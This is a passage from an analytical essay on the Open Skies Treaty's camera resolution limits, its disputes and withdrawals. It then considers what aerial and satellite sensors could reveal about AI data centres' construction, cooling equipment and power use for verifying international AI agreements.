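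Lieutenant General Vincent Stewart, director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, was more alarmed. He testified on 2 March that the amount of data and the possibilities of later processing would give Russia "incredible foundational intelligence on critical infrastructure, bases, ports, all of our facilities", as quoted in Defense News' *Pentagon Official Decries Russian Flights Over US* (2016). He also had doubts beyond this camera, and had told Congress in February 2015 that Open Skies was "designed for a different era", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Russia's Open Skies Flights Prompt DIA "Concern"*.

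General Robin Rand, commander of Air Force Global Strike Command, told Congress that Russia could break the treaty by keeping the raw data and later using "advanced digital image enhancement techniques" to sharpen the pictures past the permitted resolution. The Federation of American Scientists reproduces his written answer.

Other American officials disagreed. Brookings' *The case for Open Skies*, published that March, reports that officials at the State Department and the Joint Chiefs of Staff thought the sensors complied with the treaty and replaced film with digital recording without adding capabilities. The United States was also buying its own digital cameras. The Defense Department awarded a $37 million contract for them in the same month that Haney testified. They were to photograph a strip nearly 19 kilometres wide, one and a half times the width the Russian camera could cover.

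The United States authorised a Russian aircraft with the digital camera on 28 June 2016. According to a Russian account in Defense Mirror's *Russia To Use Digital Video Cameras On Surveillance Flights*, there were about 300 flight and ground tests over three years, and 64 experts from 22 parties attended the certification.

In September 2018 Russia presented the camera for certification on a new aircraft, the Tupolev 214. On 11 September the American delegation was the only one of the 23 present that refused to sign. Sergei Ryzhkov, head of Russia's Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, complained that the Americans had given no "explanations or reasons" and had cited direct instructions from Washington. A week after the refusal, Andrea Thompson, an American under secretary of state, told a Senate committee that the government "had to consult with some additional technical experts".

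The United States announced on 19 September that it would sign after all. *U.S. Reverses Course on Open Skies Treaty* (Reif, 2018) dates the formal signature to 24 September, while Spitzer gives 26 September. A State Department official then said that the aircraft and its sensor met all the treaty's requirements. Thompson never said publicly what the extra experts had discussed, and the United States had already approved the same camera on two other aircraft, so it is hard to see a technical reason for the refusal. The refusal had little practical effect on Russia, because a separate dispute with Georgia stopped all treaty flights that year.

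### Were the Americans right to worry?

Rand's scenario was possible but difficult, because Russia would have had to smuggle out a copy of the raw data while American specialists watched the devices. The benefit might also have been small. The American tests had shown that different ways of converting colour-filtered raw data barely changed the resolution, and the working group had tried to ensure that no known technique could produce an image with a resolution finer than 30 centimetres. But the tests covered only the methods known at the time, and Russia could have applied better methods to its copy later.

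Stewart's point about quantity is harder to dismiss, but Russia could have photographed about as many sites with film. Spitzer writes that one flight in fair weather can typically photograph 30 to 50 military sites, so Russia's seven flights over the United States in 2017 could have photographed between 210 and 350. The digital camera did not give Russia more flights or longer routes, and its 12-kilometre strip was only about half as wide as the one the American panoramic film camera could cover.

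The claim that only the recording medium had changed was also incomplete. It was true of sharpness, since experts measured both kinds of camera against the same sort of target. But black and white film records only brightness, while a colour picture of the same sharpness can also separate a green vehicle from equally bright grey gravel, or show that a building has a new roof. The Russian sensors recorded each colour in 12 bits, which allows 4,096 levels of brightness.

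Near-infrared images record light that the eye can't see. Living plants look different from dead or dying ones in them, so an analyst may notice that the greenery over a vehicle is made of cut branches. Spitzer also mentions using the images to tell conifers from broadleaved trees and to estimate the size of crops. Russia's near-infrared cameras worked only from low altitude, while Germany ordered a system that could record both colour and near-infrared from all three of its operating heights.

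Digital cameras made it easier to analyze pictures by computer. Software can line up two digital images of a port taken a year apart and mark what has moved, which would take an analyst with a magnifier much longer. Governments could already do this by scanning film, so the main gains were speed and convenience. Those gains still mattered to an intelligence agency with thousands of pictures to examine. The treaty limited how fine the detail in a picture could be, but analysts could learn considerably more from a picture without breaking that limit.

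Every member could benefit from these gains, because the right to copies covered digital files as well as film. In principle, every member could also buy similar cameras, but several could not easily afford them. In 2011 Spitzer said Bulgaria, Hungary, Romania and Ukraine were holding back for financial reasons. Romania later bought a compact system from a small German company, and Bulgaria stopped flying its Open Skies aircraft in 2019.

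Equal access did not mean that the United States and Russia gained equally. The Congressional Research Service reports Haney's view that better cameras would help Russia make up for weaknesses in its satellites. The usual answer was that Russia could get pictures at least as sharp from commercial satellites.

### What satellites changed

Spitzer notes that by 2019 the best commercial satellites, WorldView-3 and WorldView-4, offered about the same resolution as an Open Skies camera. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2017, updated June 2021) says that sharper images, with a resolution of 25 centimetres, were on sale.

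Satellite companies usually describe an image by the width of ground that one pixel covers. Spitzer says that the treaty's 30 centimetres corresponds roughly to a pixel of that size, so a satellite image sold as 30 centimetres shows about as much detail as a treaty photograph. Even 25-centimetre satellite images were only slightly sharper, matching the sharpest picture that the treaty's rounding rules allowed. Their resolution is about 50 centimetres by the ordinary photographic measure, which is still too coarse to identify a vehicle's model reliably.

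The Commission could have allowed sharper cameras to keep up. In 2011 the American scientists Sidney Drell and Christopher Stubbs proposed them, along with equipment for sampling gas and dust, to help detect secret nuclear and chemical weapons work. But Russia regarded the 30-centimetre limit as "enshrined" in the treaty, according to Spitzer, and any change needed Russia's consent. The Commission had changed the technology but kept the limit at 30 centimetres.

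By then the limit no longer hid much from a government that could buy satellite pictures, but without it the host would have had to accept aerial pictures far sharper than any on the market. A commercial satellite orbits about 700 kilometres up, while an Open Skies aircraft could fly at little more than one kilometre. The Russian camera's lenses, which resolved 30 centimetres from 6,500 metres, would by simple proportion resolve about five centimetres from 1,100 metres, if the focus and the aircraft's motion allowed it. That is five times as sharp as the satellite images described in the fact sheet, and easily enough to identify a tank's model. The host's monitors checked the altitude, and the crew had metal covers for the lenses not in use.

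A treaty member also had the right to choose its own flight route, which the host had to accept, whereas a satellite company can refuse a customer or give priority to someone else's order. Governments with excellent satellites still used that right. Almost a dozen flights by the United States and its allies over Ukraine and western Russia in 2014 "resulted in valuable data and insights", according to Anita Friedt, a State Department official quoted by Brookings. Her department was responsible for the treaty and had reason to praise it, but the United States had also increased its flights over Russia and Belarus to 16 in 2011 and was ordering copies of other members' pictures.

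Aircraft also had an advantage in cloudy weather. Satellites cannot take visible-light pictures through cloud, but an aircraft can sometimes fly underneath it, although it then photographs a narrower strip of ground. The Russian digital cameras could work from an altitude of 1,130 metres.

The cost of a flight depended on whether a country rented or owned the aircraft. Germany rented Sweden's for about 50,000 euros a flight, not counting German salaries. If the flight covered 30 to 50 sites, each site cost between 1,000 and 1,700 euros. A single high-resolution satellite scene could cost up to several thousand dollars, especially at short notice, so renting was good value. Germany then spent about 120 million euros on its own aircraft, for up to 12 national missions a year. Even if it flew all 12 every year for 20 years, the purchase would add 500,000 euros to the cost of each mission, less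 whatever other countries paid to lease the aircraft.

The flights' most lasting advantage over satellites was proof of where a picture came from. Anyone with the right software can alter a digital file, so joint handling became more important than it had been with film. A satellite company receives and processes its data alone, using methods it does not disclose. At a London seminar in 2017, a representative of the operator Surrey Satellites told Spitzer privately that satellites offered nothing to match the authenticity of Open Skies images.

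## Did limited sensors make secretive states accept observation?

President Boris Yeltsin sent the Open Skies Treaty to the Russian parliament in September 1994, but parliament did not ratify it until the spring of 2001. Many Russian officers remembered the American U-2 flights and feared that the Americans would use the new flights for spying too. Dunay and colleagues also attribute the delay to a deadlock between Yeltsin and the Duma, and to Washington's greater interest in START, a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, which made Open Skies seem less urgent in Moscow. Spitzer considers the deadlock more important than the military's opposition, so the length of the delay is weak evidence of how much Russia feared the flights. Ukraine's parliament also failed twice to ratify the treaty, in 1996 and 1998, before approving it in March 2000. Fear of espionage played only a minor part there,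 and Ukraine also worried about the cost of preparing airfields and making flights.

Russia became more cooperative after 1997 and took part in more trial flights. Dunay and colleagues highlight two benefits to Russia from the note prepared for the Duma before it ratified the treaty. Russia would, "with minimal expenditures", make up for some of the West's superiority in gathering information, and it could reduce its costs by leasing observation aircraft to countries that had none. At least part of the case for ratification was therefore about what Russia would see, rather than the limits on what others could see.

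Russia ratified the treaty even though trial flights had already revealed a good deal. They passed over its missile silos, and Spitzer reports that some gave useful information about the military equipment moved east of the Urals. Members had made 1,000 flights after 11 years, according to the OSCE, and 1,500 by early October 2019. Sixteen retired commanders and defence ministers put the total at 1,517 in a statement coordinated by the European Leadership Network. Almost a third of the flights, or roughly 30 a year, went over Russia and Belarus.

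This is good evidence that Russia could tolerate regular flights by foreign crews with cameras limited to 30-centimetre resolution. It is weaker evidence that the limit was the reason, because much else had changed since the Soviet Union refused Eisenhower's proposal.

### What had changed since 1955

The later limits on camera sharpness are a poor explanation for Moscow's change of answer. Eisenhower's offer included no such limit, but adding one would not have met the main Soviet objection. In 1955 American nuclear planners did not know where many Soviet targets were, and they did not need sharp pictures to find them. With cameras limited to a resolution of 30 centimetres, the Americans could still have mapped every Soviet air base.

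By 1989 the superpowers had already accepted observation by satellite. According to the Stimson Center, Eisenhower chose to accept satellites passing over the United States after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, and each superpower went on to photograph the other from space. The Congressional Research Service says that when the United States signed the treaty, most analysts agreed that it would provide little information that satellites did not. American flights therefore exposed few of Moscow's remaining secrets. Flights by countries without satellites exposed more, because Germany or Turkey could now look at Russian bases without asking Washington for pictures.

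Soviet policy on inspection had also changed before anyone negotiated a resolution limit. At Stockholm in 1986, the Soviet Union accepted aerial inspection of military exercises. The safeguards that Dunay and colleagues describe in that agreement concerned control of the aircraft. A representative of the inspected state passed on directions to the crew, and another official could check the navigation instruments and maps. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, announced the concession, but outsiders learned much later that he personally opposed on-site inspection. This suggests that Soviet political leaders had overruled the military. In 1987 the Soviet Union agreed to let American inspectors into missile bases and a missile factory.

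Russia also got flights of its own in return. In 2017 it made 42 flights over NATO countries, but only seven of them were over the United States. The German news agency dpa, in a report carried by Daily Sabah (2020), noted that Moscow was more interested in observing European states. Soviet negotiators had asked to fly over foreign bases in countries outside the treaty, such as the American ones in the Philippines, but dropped the demand late in the talks. The United States flew over Russia twice as often as Russia flew over the United States in 2015, and nearly three times as often over the whole period.

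### What the members argued about

Most of the disputes were about where aircraft could fly. If the resolution limits were what reassured Russia, we might expect its complaints to have focused on image sharpness instead whenever relations worsened. The table is based mainly on Spitzer's account.

| Restriction | Dates | What was in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| The United States had not opened some of its islands to Russian flights | Hawaii until 2007, others until 2016 | Access |
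| Russia barred flights within 10 km of Abkhazia and South Ossetia | From 2010 | Whether the two regions are independent states |
| Georgia refused all flights with Russian participation | From 2012 | The same question |
| Other members declined Russia's invitation to fly over Crimea | From 2014 | Whose territory Crimea is |
| Russia limited flights over Kaliningrad to 500 km | From 2014 | How much of the region one flight could cover |
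| Several states set minimum altitudes, including Russia over Moscow and Chechnya | Various | Air traffic rules, with an effect on sharpness |

The dispute over Abkhazia and South Ossetia arose from the treaty's rule that aircraft must stay at least 10 kilometres from the border of a country outside the treaty. After its war with Georgia in August 2008, Russia recognised both regions as independent, so in its view the rule now applied to their borders with Russia. Every other member still considered them part of Georgia, a treaty member. In May 2010 Russia rejected an American and Romanian flight plan that would have entered the strip beside Abkhazia. The strip hardly mattered militarily, because a panoramic camera on a high-flying aircraft can photograph ground well beyond 10 kilometres away. But accepting either side's position on the flights would have meant accepting its position on the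 border.

Georgia responded in April 2012 by refusing any flight over its territory in which Russia took part. This eventually affected every treaty member, because the Open Skies Consultative Commission allocates each year's flights by consensus. Spitzer says that Georgia's veto prevented all flights in 2018. The Congressional Research Service instead blames the American refusal to approve Russia's digital camera for delaying that year's flights. The dates support Spitzer's account, because the American refusal came only in September and cannot explain why nobody had flown since January.

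After annexing Crimea, Russia offered access to it, but the other parties refused because they thought that flying over Crimea as part of a mission over Russia would imply that they recognised the annexation. As a result, no treaty flight observed the large Russian naval base at Sevastopol. Ukraine told the 2020 review conference that the previous five years had been the treaty's most critical because the territory it covered kept shrinking, according to Ukrinform's *MFA* (2020).

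Kaliningrad was more important militarily. This Russian region on the Baltic, between Poland and Lithuania, has a naval port, early warning radars and Iskander missiles, which can carry nuclear warheads. A flight starting near Moscow could cover up to 5,500 kilometres in total, and crews had flown more than 500 kilometres of that over Kaliningrad before Russia made 500 the limit. Several members protested that the treaty required Russia to allow effective observation of its whole territory, but they kept to the limit. Russia replied that a single 500-kilometre flight could photograph up to 98 per cent of the region.

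That claim was only true under ideal conditions. Kaliningrad covers 15,125 square kilometres, so to cover 98 per cent of it in a 500-kilometre flight, an aircraft would have to photograph a strip almost 30 kilometres wide, with no overlap. The widest strip any aircraft could photograph in the 2002 tests was 28 kilometres. Spitzer thinks that full coverage would require a panoramic camera at an altitude of 10 kilometres and an almost cloudless sky, although a crew could probably photograph most of the known military sites in one flight. Under low cloud, a camera covering a three-kilometre strip would photograph about a tenth of the region. The distance limit therefore mainly hindered searches for things that move, such as missile launchers, and did not affect the sharpness of the pictures.

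Minimum altitudes affected sharpness because a camera records coarser detail from higher up. A crew with a longer lens could still achieve a resolution of 30 centimetres on a clear day, but not when cloud lay below the aircraft. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation describes the restriction over Chechnya as a denial of flights, whereas Spitzer describes it as a minimum altitude. He attributes some of these minimum altitudes to differences in national air traffic rules, and Norway and Canada had similar disputes, so not every one was an attempt to hide something.

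The United States formally accused Russia in June 2017 of violating the treaty over Kaliningrad, and retaliated with similar restrictions. It limited the length of Russian flights over Hawaii and stopped Russian crews from staying overnight at some airfields, although Russia could still observe all American territory. Russia then closed three of its Open Skies airfields to American flights. In the one major dispute about what a sensor could record, American officials objected to Russia's digital camera.

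### The American withdrawal

The United States gave notice on 22 May 2020 that it would leave the treaty, and it left on 22 November. According to Air Recognition's *USA to leave Open Skies Treaty*, President Donald Trump said of Russia, "Until they adhere, we will pull out," but also said there was a good chance of a new agreement. The United States complained about Russian restrictions on flights over Kaliningrad, Moscow, military exercises and the strip beside Abkhazia and South Ossetia. Janes also reports the restriction on that strip. The Congressional Research Service adds that Russia had reportedly failed a few times to give Open Skies aircraft priority over other air traffic.

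*Russia Says Leaving Open Skies Military Treaty* (The Moscow Times, 2021) reports that the Russian Foreign Ministry dismissed the American reasons for leaving as a pretext. Russia did restrict flights, and its argument about Kaliningrad was weak. But Kaliningrad makes up less than a thousandth of Russia's area, and the Commission had resolved some of the other complaints. By leaving, the United States gave up flights over the rest of Russia because it could not fly freely over a small, though militarily important, part of it.

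### The Russian withdrawal

In January 2021, Russia announced that it would begin leaving too, citing "lack of progress" in keeping the treaty working after the American departure. It had failed to get the remaining members to promise not to pass their images to the United States. Russia had already stopped making flights, and its strict Covid-19 quarantine rules for foreign teams effectively prevented other members from flying over it.

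Graef reports that Russian officials still left room for a reversal in February, saying Moscow could "somehow adjust" its decision if the United States clearly signaled that it was ready to return. But Russia would not accept any special procedure to make that return easier.

As a candidate, Joe Biden had criticised the American withdrawal, but as president he would have needed the votes of two-thirds of the Senate to rejoin the treaty, unless he bypassed the Senate or challenged the legality of Trump's withdrawal. On 31 March 2021 the State Department told allies that rejoining a treaty "that Russia continues to violate" would send the "wrong message". Within days the Air Force confirmed that it would retire its two observation aircraft. The Duma voted unanimously on 19 May to leave the treaty, and eight days later the United States officially told Russia that it would not return.

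President Vladimir Putin signed the withdrawal law on 7 June. Russia argued that the American departure had "seriously upset the balance of interests" among the members, according to *Russia Officially Leaves Open Skies Treaty* (Rammer 2021). NATO replied that Russia should use the six months before its withdrawal took effect to reconsider and return to full compliance. Sergei Ryabkov, the deputy foreign minister, told a conference of members on 20 July that Russia would not reconsider, and Russia left on 18 December.

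### The treaty in 2025 and 2026

The treaty still has 32 parties, according to the OSCE, but they have far less to observe. Belarusian diplomat Vasily Pavlov said in October 2025 that the two withdrawals had reduced the area the treaty covered by 80 per cent, according to BelTA's *MFA* (2025). Canada used to make more than half its flights over Russia and Belarus. NATO members do not fly over one another, so most of them were still interested only in Belarus, Ukraine, Georgia, and Bosnia and Herzegovina. In July 2021, seven months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the researcher Katarina Kertysova argued that flights over the last three were still worthwhile, according to the Arms Control Association's *Members Discuss Open Skies Treaty After Russia Withdraws*.

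Belarus remains a member but has difficulty taking part. It used to share Russia's aircraft and quota, and now has no observation aircraft, Open Skies airfields or trained staff of its own. Pavlov said Belarus had asked Germany and Romania about leasing an aircraft, and they had replied that the military and political situation made such talks impossible. He said Belarus was staying to help preserve the wider system of arms control agreements, not because the treaty added to its own security. He also suggested that other states might be considering leaving.

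At the end of 2021, only eight members had certified aircraft with sensors: Bulgaria, Canada, France, Hungary, Romania, Sweden, Turkey and Ukraine. Bulgaria's aircraft no longer flew, Canada and France shared one camera pod, and Sweden had decided to stop leasing its aircraft to others. Members had also failed to agree on how to divide the 2022 flights.

Germany has since become one of the treaty's main supporters. When its new Airbus A319 began certification flights in 2021, the German armed forces expected it to fly 20 missions a year (Fiorenza, 2021). In 2025 Germany took part in 12 multinational observation and training flights and lent the Airbus to allies and partners for their own flights, according to a German government report published by the German parliament (Deutscher Bundestag, 2026). The Commission met in April, July and October 2025, and held the treaty's fifth review conference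 in Vienna that October. The chair, Bosnia and Herzegovina, started discussions on improving procedures and technical standards for flights, according to *Bosnia chairs 5th Review Conference in Vienna* (Karimkhanov, 2025). The members are maintaining the procedures and skills, but they can no longer use them to observe either of the two largest military powers that signed the treaty.

### How much credit do the resolution limits deserve?

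The limits were not enough to keep Russia in the treaty. Cameras over Russia could record no finer detail in 2021 than in 2019, but the United States had left in the meantime. Russia had accepted observation as part of an exchange, and it left when it judged that the exchange had become unequal.

The limits could still have been necessary. In 1990 NATO and the Warsaw Pact each proposed rules for aerial inspection under the treaty on conventional forces in Europe. Neither proposal settled who would supply the aircraft, and the negotiators soon abandoned the idea. This suggests Moscow would not have accepted flights until both sides had agreed on the equipment. But the negotiators were also short of time and did not want to delay the main treaty, so the episode is weak evidence.

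Some states also accepted aerial observation without a resolution limit. Hungary and Romania did so in their own agreement, but neither had much to fear from the other's technology. The Stockholm rules also set no such limit, but they covered only military exercises, and states rarely used them for aerial inspections. Open Skies aircraft could fly over a whole country, including its missile bases. Because the host could not choose what the aircraft flew over, it had more reason to care how much detail their cameras recorded.

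The effect of the resolution limit is also hard to separate from that of the other protections. Dunay and colleagues call the taxi option, the host's right to supply the aircraft, "decisive" in winning over the Soviet military. A resolution limit would have been worthless if foreign crews could have hidden a better camera on board. After years of experience with inspections, Russia could give up some control over the aircraft and let most visitors bring their own, but it continued to treat the 30-centimetre limit as fixed. This is probably the best evidence that the limit itself mattered to Russia.

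The evidence applies only to cameras. Negotiators argued at length over infrared scanners and radar, but Graef notes that members were using neither under the treaty at the end of 2021. The treaty's record therefore cannot show whether Russia would have tolerated regular flights that recorded which factories were warm at night.

The 30-centimetre limit was probably necessary for Russia to accept flights over its whole territory, but it was not the main reason Russia accepted them. Political change in Moscow better explains why the Soviet Union agreed to observation when it did, and the flights and pictures Russia received in return better explain why it stayed in the treaty for almost twenty years.

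## What could Open Skies sensors learn about an AI data centre?

Nearly all the electricity that AI chips use turns into heat, and most large AI data centres get rid of that heat with outdoor equipment. An Open Skies aircraft could photograph this equipment, record how warm it was and make a radar image of the buildings through cloud. Analysts study data centres in commercial satellite photographs, the sharpest of which match the treaty's 30-centimetre limit, so their work is the best guide to what the aircraft's cameras would show.

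The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examines one site under construction in the United Arab Emirates and another in use in Memphis, Tennessee. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, explains in its *Methodology* how it estimates power from a count of cooling units. Their evidence overlaps, because the satellite study's author had also worked on Epoch AI's database.

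As a first guide to what each sensor could show, the table gives the number of resolution steps that fit across each object.

| Object | Photograph (30 cm) | Heat image (50 cm) | Radar image (3 m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small cooling fan, 1 m wide | 3 | 2 | One third |
| Large cooling-tower fan, 5.5 m wide | 18 | 11 | 2 |
| Data centre covering 100,000 m², if square | 1,050 | 630 | 105 |

### What a photograph shows

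According to the Federation of American Scientists, an analyst can already identify the main parts of a large site at a resolution of 50 centimetres. The data halls are the biggest buildings and usually have flat, pale roofs. Backup generators look like thin boxes in rows beside the halls, while gas turbines are larger and have round exhaust stacks. A substation, which receives high-voltage power from the grid, usually looks like a grey concrete yard full of thin metal frames, although in hot countries it may be indoors. A warehouse can have an equally large roof, but it has lorries and loading bays around it instead of coolers and generators.

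Cooling towers have fans several feet across, which show up clearly. Air-cooled chillers have grids of much smaller fans, which, according to the study, are generally distinct only at resolutions finer than 30 centimetres. Epoch AI finds images with a resolution of 30 centimetres or better helpful for counting them. An Open Skies analyst could therefore count the chillers but might have to guess how many fans each one had.

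The treaty's resolution limit would prevent inspectors from counting the fans on a chiller, and the number of fans helps to show how much heat the chiller can remove. Inspectors could count them from a lower-flying aircraft without learning anything about the AI models inside. A data centre's most valuable secrets are indoors, whereas a tank's sensitive fittings can be seen from the air.

Construction is easy to follow because it changes large areas of ground. Khazna, a data centre builder in the United Arab Emirates, announced on 15 October 2024 that it had broken ground at Ajman. A free satellite image from the day before, at only 10-metre resolution, showed the outline of the site and disturbed earth. On 21 April 2025 Khazna announced that the steel structures were complete, but an image from 3 April showed unfinished foundations, and the metal frames were only nearing completion in August.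 The Federation of American Scientists acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". Images taken before the roof goes on can also show the floor layout, which may let analysts estimate how many rows of computers the hall will hold.

Aerial photographs showed that Elon Musk's company xAI had exceeded a limit on gas turbines at its Colossus data centre in Memphis. xAI had permission for 15 temporary turbines, but photographs taken on a commissioned flight in spring 2025 showed 35. Residents complained, and xAI began removing the extra turbines. A satellite image from October showed 12, below the 15 that a new permit allowed. The photographs were good evidence of how many turbines xAI had installed, but not of how many it was running.

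### What radar would add

Radar with a resolution of three metres would not show the small fans, and a row of chillers would probably merge into a single strip. The data halls would still be obvious. Metal reflects radar strongly, so an analyst could probably see a steel frame going up. The Federation of American Scientists leaves radar to future research, so these are inferences from the sizes of the objects. Analysts could follow the early groundwork in the pictures of Ajman at 10 metres, which offers some support, although radar and visible light show different things.

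Radar would be most useful in a cloudy country. If a government had promised to stop building data centres, a radar flight could show whether a building had gone up on a cleared field, even in winter, when a camera might show only cloud.

### From cooling units to megawatts

Epoch AI first identifies the type of cooling equipment. It then estimates how much heat each unit can remove from the number of fans, their diameter and the floor space the unit takes up, using patterns in the specifications of hundreds of products. Two formulas convert the result into power:

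IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

IT power is the electricity that the computing equipment can draw. The cooling overhead corrects for the heat that power supplies and lighting also give off. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of the whole site's power to its IT power. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for most others.

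The first part of the method has worked well where analysts could check it. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, they saw seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit gave the towers' capacity as 144,480 gallons of water a minute, which is about 212 megawatts by the industry's standard conversion. But cooling capacity can be much higher than the power the computers use. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts the IT power of each building there at 79 megawatts.

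Colossus 2, xAI's second data centre in Memphis, illustrates the full calculation. A satellite image from 8 September 2025 showed 121 air-cooled chillers. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimates that they could support 200 megawatts, or about 1.65 megawatts each. *xAI's Colossus 2 First Gigawatt Datacenter*, by SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells research on the chip industry, counts 119 chillers on 22 August and also estimates roughly 200 megawatts. If that figure is IT power, the whole site would draw 280 megawatts at a peak PUE of 1.4.

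Epoch AI expects 80 per cent of its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which here means a range of about 143 to 280 megawatts. The estimate of cooling capacity could in principle be off by a factor of two, which would widen the range to 100 to 400 megawatts.

SpaceX, whose AI division now owns the chips, said in a filing for its share sale that the first group had about 110,000 processors and 210 megawatts of "compute power". Epoch AI takes the 210 megawatts to cover only the AI servers. Adding its usual 14 per cent for other computing equipment gives a total of 239 megawatts. Compared with that total, the estimate from the chillers was about 16 per cent too low.

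Some of the method's other results overstate its accuracy. Epoch AI's estimates fell between 77 and 118 per cent of the figures it could compare them with, but it had tuned the model using the same reference data. The method also depends on analysts identifying the equipment correctly. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, they mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, an unrealistic amount for a building of that size.

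Even a correct figure for cooling shows only how much IT power a building could support, and an overhead camera cannot see how many of the racks inside are occupied. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate from cooling equipment that four buildings in Inner Mongolia could support 286 megawatts of IT power. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* gives a forecast of only 216 megawatts for the same buildings, because it applies a reported rack occupancy rate of about 76 per cent for the area.

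### Heat from aircraft and from satellites

A finished building may stand idle for months while technicians install its chips. At OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, two buildings looked complete on 24 March 2026, but a month later a statement from Oracle, which owns the chips, suggested that the buildings were not yet running. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* eventually estimated that they started operating on 23 May, based partly on how long earlier buildings had taken. Epoch AI had also looked at the number of parked cars.

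Photographs sometimes contain better clues. Cottier and Bye saw what looked like water vapour above a cooling tower at Horinger, and coloured "ghosts" around some of the fans. A satellite can record each colour at a slightly different moment, so a turning blade appears in a different place in each colour. An Open Skies camera that recorded all its colours at once would not produce these ghosts, although its overlapping frames might show the blades in different positions.

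An infrared line scanner would detect heat from the data centre. The Federation of American Scientists lists roofs, walls, chillers and substations as likely sources, though it also leaves thermal images to future research. At a resolution of 50 centimetres, an analyst could probably distinguish a working chiller from an idle one beside it. Epoch AI already uses thermal images from drones to help determine when a site is operating. The treaty offers no such experience, because no member was using an infrared scanner at the end of 2021.

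Satellites can now take similar infrared images at a coarser resolution. The British company SatVu launched HotSat-1 in June 2023 with an infrared imager that had a resolution of 3.5 metres (European Space Agency). HotSat-2 followed on 30 March 2026 and is operational (World Meteorological Organization, *Satellite*). A third satellite's first pictures appeared in December (SatNews, *SatVu Releases HotSat-3 First Light Images as Thermal Demand Rises*, 2026). SatVu plans to have eight satellites, and Hydrosat (2026) has announced a separate group of thermal satellites that would cover the Earth daily.

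A pixel 3.5 metres wide covers as much ground as 49 pixels 50 centimetres wide. That is too coarse to examine individual small fans, but it may be enough to tell which parts of a site are working. In December 2025, SatVu released a 3.5-metre image of a data centre in Rockdale, Texas, in which active cooling systems and transformers stood out from dormant ones, according to Satellite Evolution Group's *SatVu releases first-of-its-kind thermal image revealing true operational activity* (2025). SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026) says that HotSat-2 imaged a Cuban refinery two days before the government announced its first products from domestic crude oil. SatVu is describing its own product in both cases, but the basic claim is plausible because large machines give off a lot of heat when they run.

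The Rockdale site mines bitcoin, but its chips turn electricity into heat just as those in an AI data centre do. A thermal image can therefore show that a building's chips are running without showing whether they are mining bitcoin or running AI.

An aircraft would provide more detail than a satellite, but satellites could return more often and would not need the host's permission. An Open Skies host knew days ahead that an aircraft was coming, which would give a data centre's operator time to pause a training run and let the chips cool. A run that lasts months would lose little from a day's interruption. Warm chillers would therefore be good evidence that a site was working, but cold ones would be weak evidence that it had stopped. If satellites passed frequently, the operator would have to keep pausing the run and would lose more training time.

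Measuring a data centre's power use from its heat would be harder than telling whether its equipment is busy or idle, because wind and air temperature affect how warm a surface looks, and evaporative cooling towers carry away much of their heat as water vapour. Counting the coolers in a photograph is currently the better-tested way to estimate power use.

### What no picture from above can show

According to the Federation of American Scientists, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that it was difficult to tell from satellite images how many chips a data centre has, what type they are or how much power they use. Their view now seems too pessimistic about power at large sites with recognisable cooling, at least about power capacity. They were right that the number and type of chips are hard to determine, because the chips are under a roof.

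The type of chip matters because some chips do far more computing with the same electricity. Epoch AI measures computing capacity in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. It estimates that each megawatt of IT power supports about 1,240 H100 equivalents at Abilene and about 480 at Horinger. An inspector who knew only the megawatts could misjudge a site's computing capacity by a factor of more than two.

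Epoch AI usually fills this gap with records of who bought which chips and when. Cottier and Bye assumed that Huawei's chips at Horinger took four months to get from sale to use. They estimated that the working buildings there had the capacity of 81,000 H100s, with a 90 per cent range of 36,000 to 141,000. The top of that range is almost four times the bottom, even though they had sharp photographs and estimates of Huawei's sales.

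A camera also cannot show who is using the chips. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic announced in May 2026 that it would use all the computing capacity at the first Colossus site. The contract put different models on the same chips without requiring any change outside. Anthropic shares Colossus 2 with the coding company Cursor and SpaceX's own AI division.

Training a model and answering users' questions can both keep a building's chips busy, so an inspector would see the same coolers and generators in either case. A single heat image could not show which was happening either. An inspector would need measurements from inside the building to tell them apart.

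### Small, shared and hidden sites

The pictures are most useful at very large sites. The Federation of American Scientists concentrates on sites with a capacity of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, because smaller ones are often in ordinary buildings in cities or industrial estates and may have no distinctive equipment outside. Even a large data hall can be too plain to recognise unless the analyst already knows where to look.

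Epoch AI usually starts its search for a data centre with a news report, a permit or a company announcement. After reading that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, its analysts searched satellite images of the county, found a large area of cleared land and matched the buildings to an Amazon site in Indiana. Searching one county is a much smaller task than searching a whole country. On 3 December 2026 Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a range of 30 to 79 per cent. In September, when the estimate was 44 per cent, the database held 86 sites, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Its analysts had been looking mainly for sites whose owners were not trying to hide them.

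The power used by AI chips is also harder to estimate at sites they share with ordinary servers. Horinger has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings, but one zone has far fewer cooling towers, so Cottier and Bye concluded that it was unlikely to contain powerful AI chips. This method works when AI chips are in a separate building. If they share a hall with ordinary servers, the same coolers serve both, and a photograph can't show how much power each uses.

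A determined government could also hide the usual signs of a data centre. Wasil, Reed and colleagues suggest in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) that it could build underground, pump waste heat into a large body of water, disguise the site as a power plant, or spread its chips over several smaller sites. They still consider infrared promising for finding concealed data centres, because the heat is hard to mask.

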